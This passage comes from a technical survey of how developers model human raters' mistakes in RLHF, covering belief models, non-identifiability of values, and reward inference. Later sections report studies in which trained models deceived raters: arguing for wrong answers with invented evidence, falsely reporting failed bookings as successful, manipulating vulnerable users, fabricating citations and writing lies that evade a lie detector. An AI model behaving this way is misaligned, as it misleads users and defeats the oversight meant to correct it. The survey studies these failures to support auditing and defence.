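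The substitute's features can differ from the rater's, as long as one fixed linear formula translates them into the rater's features, both for what really happened and for what the rater believes. For example, if the substitute has separate features for "no buffer overflow" and "no leaked password", and the rater thinks only of "secure", a weighted sum of the two could serve as the translation.

This is why Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a language model. Tools called sparse autoencoders translate a language model's internal activity linearly into features that people can interpret. If raters' own features are also linear functions of that activity, an adapted language model could supply the substitute's features without anyone listing them. The model would have to represent both what the AI did and what a rater would believe after seeing part of it.

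A larger set of features is more likely to achieve covering, which means including everything that raters care about, but it makes completeness harder to achieve because the feedback has to determine more values. If the AI's behaviour varies in 4,000 independent ways within the language model's representation, raters' beliefs have to vary in at least as many, unless the developer can rule out some values in advance. The representation must also capture what the raters missed. If the language model fails to detect the same security hole as the raters, it would give the insecure program the same features as a secure one.

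Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal. The experiments by Lang and colleagues come closer to testing the basic idea, but they used a simulated rater, known beliefs and tasks with only a few possible outcomes.

### What raters think the AI can do

Raters also have beliefs about what an AI will do next. Suppose one clip shows a self-driving car taking a short road along a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that learns to prefer it and drives imperfectly may go over the edge. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters take this into account. In their model, a rater adds up how good each action in a clip is, assuming that the AI will afterwards behave as the rater expects. The probability that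 the rater prefers one clip to another is a logistic function of the difference between their totals.

They tested whether such beliefs affect real choices by asking people to compare simulated driving videos. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake a slower car, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

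People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

The study excluded 121 of its 259 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and used only answers given with the highest confidence. Both filters came after the introductory video, which may have affected people's confidence, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. The crash may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, then had GPT-4 rate the car's safety based on their comments.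 The ratings were lower for participants who had seen the crash. This shows that they had formed a worse opinion of the car, but not that the opinion caused their choices.

In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues measured what mistaken beliefs cost. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding two cliffs, and in a fixed share of its steps it moved at random. Simulated raters compared its paths on the assumption of some share of random steps, which could be wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average return, where higher is better:

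| Random steps the rater assumes | Agent with none | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, but for the agent with 10% random steps, raters who assumed a flawless agent produced a better policy than raters who were right. Correct beliefs also helped only a little for the two clumsiest agents, so the simulation supports the general idea better than it supports any precise rule.

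Dandekar and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage in a simple setting, where raters compare single actions without random error and the policy can choose separately in each situation. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the policy's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, this limit is ten times the rater's error.

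Lang and Forré would adjust for a rater's mistaken belief when interpreting the labels. Dandekar and colleagues would rather correct the belief itself, by telling raters about the AI's known limitations or showing them examples of its current behaviour between rounds of training. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer who left out the failures could use the same method to steer the labels.

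Accurate examples could also help with the agent that hides failed installations. When that agent always tries to install CUDA with error messages switched off, a log that mentions only the driver always means a hidden failure. A rater who had learned this from representative examples would value the log at −5 instead of −2. That is below the −4 for an open failure, so hiding errors would no longer raise the agent's rating. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge its average value correctly even without seeing everything it did. Real raters would have to keep relearning how the policy behaves, because it changes during training.

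## Whether data alone can separate a rater's errors from a rater's values

To use a belief model, a developer has to know what the raters believed. Learning both the raters' mistakes and their values from their behaviour would be more convenient, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that this would be hard even with unlimited data. He imagines a developer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The developer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it leaves out every practical difficulty, and he considers it far from solved.

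An AI with this table could predict the person perfectly and imitate them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it would have to discard the mistakes, and the table does not mark which choices are mistakes. More accurate prediction can't help, because the predictions are already perfect. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people act almost rationally and a simple description of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

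### Opposite values, same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this claim. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. The planner, which contains all of the person's biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into choices, and an observer sees only those choices.

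Suppose a rater compares a long answer that contains a mistake with a short, correct one, and picks the long one. At least four pairs fit:

| Value of the long answer | Value of the short answer | How the rater chooses | What an AI should write for this rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Picks the answer they value more | The long answer |
| −1 | 1 | Picks the answer they value less | The short answer |
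| 0 | 0 | Picks the long answer whatever they value | Either |
| −1 | 1 | Tries to pick the answer they value more, but mistakes length for correctness | The short answer |

More comparisons would not separate the first two rows, because a rater who always picks what they value most makes the same choices in every situation as a rater with the opposite values who always picks what they value least. The Dawid–Skene model has the same problem with swapped labels.

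The third row leads to a more general result. A planner that ignores the reward function can produce any behaviour, so a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, or the values it represents.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair of values and errors by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and showed that choosing the simplest pair does not single out the true one.

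Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few symbols to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Two other wrong pairs are close to the simplest possible. In one, the person values doing exactly what they do, and in the other, the person values nothing and acts by rote. Each needs little more than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. No pair that fits can have a much shorter program than that, because any such pair can be used to generate the behaviour.

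Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than these. They note that a full account of human bias would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a good reason to think that the true pair is complicated, but a weaker reason to think that something simpler could produce the same behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated too. The argument about reversed values does not depend on the conjecture, since the opposite of the true pair would be about as simple as the true pair even if the true pair were the simplest of all.

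A developer can exclude the reversed pair by assuming that people tend to choose what they value. But this assumption doesn't exclude the first row of the table, where the rater makes no mistakes and wants long, wrong answers.

### What gold labels add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the developer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as rational. The developer cannot get these from observation. People make such assumptions constantly, and they must share some of them, because they often agree when they judge someone to be irrational.

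Gold labels supply one for factual questions. The developer decides that the rater's task is to favour correct answers, and trusts some other process to identify them. Any departure from the gold label is then an error by definition. In the example, a gold label for the short answer excludes the first and third rows. The developer does not have to choose between the second and fourth, because the short answer is the right target in both.

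This does not work for matters of taste, where using an expert's choice as a gold label would replace the rater's values with the expert's.

Evidence about how someone reached a choice can also help separate their errors from their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and his confidence may have convinced her that his hand is even better. Her reasoning would show which she wants, if an observer could tell what each step referred to. A rater's written explanation is similar evidence, but the developer has to assume it is accurate.

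In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested how much such assumptions help. Shah explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that they simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, then trained a neural network to infer the planner and the rewards together. Without further assumptions, an AI that optimised the inferred rewards earned about zero on average, no better than if it had optimised random rewards.

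The researchers then tried assuming either that the agents were nearly rational or that the true rewards were known for half of the tasks, much as gold labels are available for some items. Both approaches did slightly better than treating the agents as rational apart from random noise, once the comparison allowed for the neural network's own inaccuracy. Knowing half of the rewards was on average only a little better than assuming near-rationality, which surprised Shah. Because the network was considerably inaccurate, the study is better evidence that some assumption is necessary than of how much a good one can achieve.

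### How much a slightly wrong model costs

Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate inferred values.

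A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it could easily do worse.

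They also simulated a person who cares about a task but puts it off until the last of nine days. After six days, a model that assumed rational choice with random noise assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. A model that allowed for people overvaluing the near future never assigned that a high probability.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, for any data set and any assumed model, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values are inferred badly wrong, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. This person is unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the data, but only if they hold one particular set of values. The data are therefore strong evidence for those values, but the developer's model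 doesn't include this quirk and so infers different ones. The proof requires actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, and Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result limits the error:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the limit on the squared error is 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. This limit is proportional to D, so halving the error requires a D four times smaller.

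The result depends on two assumptions:

- Exactly one set of values fits the person's behaviour best.
- The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the values, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. This has to hold for both the person and the model.

The second assumption, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, coming to value chocolate more never makes them switch. Even random slips can violate this assumption. If a rater records the wrong choice 10% of the time, the probability of choosing the worse answer levels off at 10% as the score gap grows, but the assumption requires the logarithm of that probability to fall ever faster. Such slips only shrink the fitted score gaps, so inference can still be fairly accurate when the assumption fails.

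Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of a human model affects the values inferred with it, using simulations and data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then tried to infer the position of the landing pad, using assumed models that ranged from a near-perfect player to the imitation itself. The closer the assumed model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and small differences between the models never caused large errors. But the "values" in this test were a single number, and the researchers improved the assumed model by mixing in the imitation, which they had already treated as correct. A developer has no correct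 model of real raters to mix in, so attempts to improve a rater model may not make it more accurate.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject both assumptions and the measure of error. Many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and nobody has shown that log-concavity is typical. Two reward functions can also be numerically close but rank the options in opposite order. If raters prefer answer A 51% of the time and a slight bias lowers this to 49%, the fitted gap moves only from 0.04 to −0.04, but the other answer now ranks higher. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all possible strategies identically. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred values.

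The two papers are compatible, because Skalse and Abate ask when the error is certain to stay small, while Hong and colleagues measured what happened in experiments with particular biases. For training an AI, a guarantee matters more than the typical case, because a strongly optimized policy is likely to find answers that the inferred values score too highly.

### When irrationality helps

Human error can make values easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers who planned different distances ahead. The most far-sighted driver merged between two cars regardless of the driver's values. Short-sighted drivers also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned could therefore learn more from a short-sighted driver. Given four possible sets of values,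 the observer typically gave the true one a probability of about 50% with the most short-sighted driver and 25%, the same as a blind guess, with the most far-sighted one.

Raters' random errors can be useful for the same reason. A rater who always picks the better answer reveals only which one is better. If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the share of errors also shows how much better it is.

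The benefit depends on using the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as rational with random noise, the inferred values were often less accurate than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming random noise. These results are the best argument for building known biases into rater models, though they come entirely from simulations. Chan and colleagues note that with real people, researchers cannot check the inferred values without some other way of knowing what those people want.

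The type of bias also affects what the data leave undetermined. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses this for models of people whose preferences between a sooner and a later reward can change as time passes.

### Options the rater never considered

A model can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

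In simulations, the robot's loss depended on how the options it assumed differed from the person's real ones. If the robot assumed every option the person really had, plus a better one that the person lacked, it lost 0.23 points on average compared with a robot that had the right options. If it also left out some of the person's real options, the average loss was 2.06. In that case the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot considers, so the robot infers the opposite of the truth. For example, a person who can only choose between two long paths through lava takes the slightly safer one. A robot that assumes shorter, safer paths were available infers that the person prefers long paths and lava. Such reversals were rare, and a few extreme cases produced most of the average loss.

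Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that a person has too many options rather than too few, and should check unlikely choices with the person. For language models, the format of the task can prevent much of the problem. A rater who compares two answers has both on the screen, though they may not read both to the end. A rater who writes an example answer gives the best one they can think of. A developer who treats it as the best possible answer makes the same mistake as the robot about which options the person was choosing from.

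### Better models or better feedback

Developers can model people more accurately or collect feedback that is easier to interpret. Recent theory shows that what they can learn from people's choices depends heavily on the model they assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. If all we know is that such a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, we can identify their best option, essentially by copying their latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much they value the other options. That becomes possible if their choices gradually settle into a pattern like the Bradley–Terry model, with a known level of randomness. This guarantee rests on the assumption about how people choose, so a developer who gets the assumption wrong loses it.

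Shah now puts more weight on changing the feedback. He told Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. In his view, an AI asked to plan a city should read about urban planning, survey the future residents and regularly check its plans with the person who asked for them. It would get much less than a fifth of its information from watching people.

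Asking people does not avoid Christiano's problem, because their answers are also behaviour and may also be mistaken. But it can make the necessary assumptions more plausible. Suppose most raters prefer an answer with an invented citation. Collecting more votes in the same way cannot reveal whether they missed the invention or don't mind it. If the developer shows them that the source does not exist and they change their minds, the earlier choice was probably a mistake. This conclusion assumes that people's informed choices reflect their values better than their uninformed ones, a normative assumption that is much easier to defend than a complete theory of how raters go wrong.

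## AI systems that mislead their raters: what a rater model reveals and what it rewards

So far the answer with the invented citation has been fixed, and the developer only had to interpret the raters' approval of it. In training, the answers change because the policy learns to write more of whatever raters approve of. The rater model then has to cover kinds of answers that did not exist when the developer fitted it.

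### How RLHF changed people's error rates

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. They trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, and the other was to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

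Then 35 people judged the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
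|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The 24% and 18% rises the study is known for are therefore percentage points. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. Raters spent at least as much time on the answers produced after RLHF, so they had not become lazier. The RLHF-trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote.

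A later examination of the code casts doubt on how typical this training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the stories. A policy trained this way can learn to argue better but not to be right. Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the reward model the full story and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

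They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The shortened stories were therefore not the whole cause of the original result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because real raters often cannot check everything either.

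The study is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But real people judged those answers, and their error rates shifted by about 20 points when the policy changed. A developer who measured a 41% false-approval rate before RLHF and kept using that figure afterwards would have been badly wrong.

### Misleading only some users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

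In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation. It encouraged their habits and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

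All of these users were language models. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the chatbots. Training on simulated approval may therefore exaggerate the problem.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. Before release, the automated evaluations had looked good and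 the users who tried the update had liked it. Only some expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. Harmful content such as false product claims or disinformation became more common in 18 of 20 before-and-after comparisons. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. False claims in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, and disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell. Human participants preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to people, but the study doesn't show that the false claims caused it.

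*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) tested open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF and similar methods, and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models. Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of the citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

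We would expect this if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations when asked, whether or not it knew any. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. The study's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

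### A correction that favours misleading answers

A rater model can help a policy benefit from raters' mistakes, even though it should prevent this. An example with made-up numbers shows how.

Suppose a policy can write two kinds of answers. Honest answers are correct 60% of the time. Misleading answers, which back every claim with an impressive citation, are correct 50% of the time. Raters approve 90% of correct answers of both kinds. They approve 30% of the wrong honest answers and 60% of the wrong misleading ones. The approval rates are then

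honest: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%

misleading: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75%

Training on raw approval favours the misleading answers by 9 points. Now suppose the developer corrects for the raters' errors with a confusion matrix measured on honest answers, before the policy began writing the other kind. If raters approve a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, the calculation used earlier for rater D gives

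estimated share correct = (approval − b) / (a − b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the estimate is 0.36/0.6 = 60% for honest answers, which is right, and 0.45/0.6 = 75% for misleading ones, which is 25 points too high. The correction widens the misleading answers' lead from 9 points to 15.

This happens with any fixed confusion matrix that describes better-than-chance but imperfect raters. The formula is linear, with a slope of 1/(a − b), or 1.67 here, so it enlarges every difference in approval without changing the order. This is useful if raters make errors at the same rates on all answers, because those errors shrink the differences. But if one kind of answer wins approval by deceiving raters, the formula enlarges that advantage too.

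The effect on training can be large. Suppose 10% of the policy's answers are misleading at first, and it is trained with the idealised form of RLHF with a penalty of β = 0.1. Training on raw approval raises that share to 21%, and on the corrected score to 33%.

Measuring error rates separately for misleading answers solves the problem. The estimated share correct becomes (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60) = 50%, so honest answers lead by 10 points, and training reduces the misleading share to 4%. But the estimate is sensitive to the measured rates. If the developer estimated b at 55% instead of 60%, the estimated share correct would be 57%, and at 65% it would be 40%. The developer also has to get these rates from gold labels, because votes alone cannot identify errors that depend on an answer's content.

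### The gap between approval and correctness

In the example, approval exceeds correctness by 6 points for honest answers and by 25 for misleading ones. A developer could therefore track the gap between the reward model's predicted approval and a separate prediction of correctness, and treat a widening gap as a sign of manipulation.

Correctness must not be predicted from approval alone. With the fixed confusion matrix, the estimated gap is 66 − 60 = 6 points for honest answers and 75 − 75 = 0 for misleading ones, so the misleading answers look safer.

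Gold labels on the policy's current answers provide the missing information, and a modest number can be enough. Among 100 misleading answers, about 50 are wrong. At the old error rates, raters would approve 15 of those 50, give or take about 3 by chance, but they will actually approve about 30. Gold labels from before training would not reveal this, because they cover answers that the policy no longer writes.

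A developer with 100 such labels could also count the correct answers without a rater model, but the rater model helps explain the count. If correctness has fallen while raters' error rates have stayed the same, the policy has become worse at its task. If raters now approve twice the share of wrong answers, the policy has become better at getting mistakes past them. Once the developer has measured the new error rates, they can use the rater model to estimate correctness from cheap approvals of similar answers.

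Rare manipulation is much harder to find this way. If 2% of answers are misleading, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, and the share of all wrong answers that raters approve rises only from 30% to 30.7%. The developer has to look where manipulation is likely, such as among the highest-scoring answers or types of answer that have recently become more common. Williams and colleagues point out that their targeted chatbots' manipulation would show only in conversations like those in training, so general benchmarks miss it.

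An experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), which Naboulsi describes, suggests that this also applies to larger models. They trained a frontier-scale model on 80 tasks whose graders it could exploit. The model then misbehaved well beyond those tasks, yet it seemed as aligned as before in the developer's automated audit and many of its standard alignment tests.

Signals from inside a model cannot always replace gold labels. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on two models. Other researchers had deliberately trained the first to write flawed programs when the prompt contained a trigger. On that model the probe separated good from bad programs almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 on a scale where 50 is chance. On the second, which came from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF experiment, it did little better than chance.

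The result shows that a probe tested on deliberate sabotage may not detect the mistakes that raters miss after RLHF. Another probe might still find a usable signal in the model's activity. But there may be no signal to find if the policy can't distinguish its wrong answers from correct ones, which is plausible for a model that had seen only part of some problems. A developer needs gold labels on the policy's own answers to find out whether a probe works.

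### When the corrected score becomes the reward

A developer who has measured the raters' error rates might use them to correct the reward. Suppose the raters approve a share b of the wrong answers of some kind, but the rater model assumes a lower share b′. If a share c of these answers is correct, the corrected score is too high by

(1 − c)(b − b′) / (a − b′)

This is the 25-point error in the example (0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6). The error grows with the share of wrong answers and with how much the rater model underestimates how often raters approve wrong answers. Training on the corrected score therefore favours answers that are often wrong in ways the rater model does not account for.

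Suppose the developer adds the 60% rate for answers with invented citations to the rater model. The policy might then start citing real sources that do not support its claims. If 45% of these answers are correct and raters approve 70% of the wrong ones, approval is 79%. If the rater model treats these answers as honest, it will estimate that 82% of them are correct.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a similar correction, using a lie detector as the rater model. They created about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a lie that contradicted the information in the prompt. They trained the detector on a language model's internal activity, using known labels for 5% of the data. Simulated raters then compared the remaining answers. They scored a truthful answer 1, a lie the detector missed 2, and a lie it flagged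 −1, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

With these values, lying at random is worthwhile only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. Yet policies trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies, because they had learned to write lies that it misses. GRPO makes this possible because the policy tries several answers to each question and learns which ones score best. Policies trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates.

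The detector did improve honesty under some conditions. When it caught 95% of lies, the GRPO policy lied in only 8% of its answers. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped. At a catch rate of about 70%, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, but lying fell towards zero as the penalty increased.

Part of this honesty may be fragile, because at high catch rates the reward model apparently had too few examples of undetected lies to learn to reward them. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model, policies generally lied more at the same catch rate. A developer who improved the reward model without improving the detector could therefore end up with a less honest policy.

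The raters in this experiment followed a fixed rule, and every lie contradicted something in the prompt. Outside the experiment, misleading answers are often harder to define, and a detector of lies may miss honest mistakes that are persuasive.

### Why a small average error can matter

A score's accuracy on ordinary answers does not show how it will perform when a policy searches for the highest score. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied this with simulated robots. At each step, a policy that imitated demonstrations proposed a plan, and a planner generated 256 variations on it. A scorer trained on human or simulated comparisons rated the variations, and the planner favoured those with the highest scores.

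They proved a limit on how misleading the scores can be:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × s

Both gains are those of the chosen plans over the average plan. The scorer's errors have a standard deviation of σ across the available plans, and s measures how selective the planner is. For a planner that keeps the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1), which is about 16 for the single best of 256 and 3 for the best of 10.

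If σ is 0.05, for example, the best of 256 plans could be overrated by as much as 0.8. The error is this large when the scorer is almost right about 255 plans and very wrong about the one it ranks first. The same arithmetic applies to a language model's answers, and the overrated answer may be the one that misleads the raters.

Such errors occurred in the experiments. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer, which the imitation policy did in all 10 runs. Bakshi and Bose compared 300 pairs of clips themselves. When they had a preference, it matched the true ranking about 98% of the time. The resulting scorer predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly. But when the planner searched hard for a high score, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, and the hand pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle.

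The problem came from 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When the researchers filled in the true order of those pairs, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Training only on the pairs with a clear preference did not help. This suggests a risk for methods such as RGPO, which drop comparisons classed as ties, although nobody has tested whether language models have the same problem.

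Accuracy on held-out labels did not show whether a scorer would be accurate on the planner's own candidates. Another drawer scorer, trained on 500 simulated labels, predicted 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. Checking the scorer on those candidates worked much better. Bakshi and Bose used the true order of 100 pairs to limit how hard the planner searched. On the drawer task and one other, the robot then succeeded every time and kept 86–94% of the imitation policy's performance.

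When the person who supplied the original labels also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, the planner barely searched, and the robot opened the drawer in all 10. A check by the same rater can share the scorer's bias, as held-out labels do, but ties were probably the main problem here. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for the ties raised the first person's result to 10 of 10.

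Search did not always do harm, and in a window-opening task it improved performance with every number of labels. None of these robots misled anyone. The failures occurred because the scorer was unreliable on unfamiliar plans. The study is therefore evidence about how selection affects a flawed score, and it applies to a model of human error only by analogy.

### Auditing, rewarding and refitting

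A developer can use a rater model solely to audit the policy, include it in the reward without refitting it, or include it in the reward and keep refitting it.

| Use of the rater model | Gold labels needed | What happens if the rater model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | On a sample of the policy's current answers | The developer may miss manipulation, but training does not seek out the error |
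| In the reward, fixed | Once, before training | Training favours the answers that the model overrates |
| In the reward, refitted during training | In every round, with a separate sample for audits | Training favours overrated answers until the next refit |

An audit gives the developer a measurement that the policy has not been directly trained against, but the policy still has an incentive to mislead because it learns from ordinary approval. The measurement becomes less reliable if the developer repeatedly adjusts the training and keeps whichever policy passes the audit. Still, choosing among 10 policies is far less selective than reinforcement learning, which may compare millions of answers.

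The lie-detector experiment gives some support for keeping a separate check. Many lies that the detector missed still scored higher on it than truthful answers did. A stricter threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend monitoring with a detector that was not used in the labelling.

Putting the rater model in the reward is a stronger measure because it can give honest answers a higher reward than misleading ones, as the right error rates do in the worked example. The risk is that blocking one way of misleading raters makes the AI more likely to learn another. Williams and colleagues saw this when they had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the second AI often failed to recognise as harmful.

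Refitting addresses this directly, as long as the policy does not also mislead the process that produces the new labels. The most encouraging result comes from the planner study. With 500 simulated labels in total, using half of them on the planner's own attempts raised average performance on the drawer task from 504 to 834. The imitation policy scored 898 on the same task.

Those labels came from a noisy version of the true score, which the robot could not influence. If the developer instead refits on fresh votes from raters whom the policy has learned to mislead, the new votes will contain the same errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

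On this evidence, the safest use of a rater model is auditing with fresh gold labels. Using one in the reward is easier to justify when the developer estimates its error rates from the policy's current answers, keeps the policy close to a trusted starting point during training, and holds back some gold labels for audits. A confusion matrix estimated before training and never updated meets none of these conditions by itself.

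### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trained a language model on human approval corrected by a rater model and then measured how often it misled people. The claims that a fixed confusion matrix makes manipulation worse and that separate error rates would reverse the effect therefore rest on arithmetic. The lie-detector and planner studies show that optimisation can exploit similar corrections, but neither used a model of human raters' errors.

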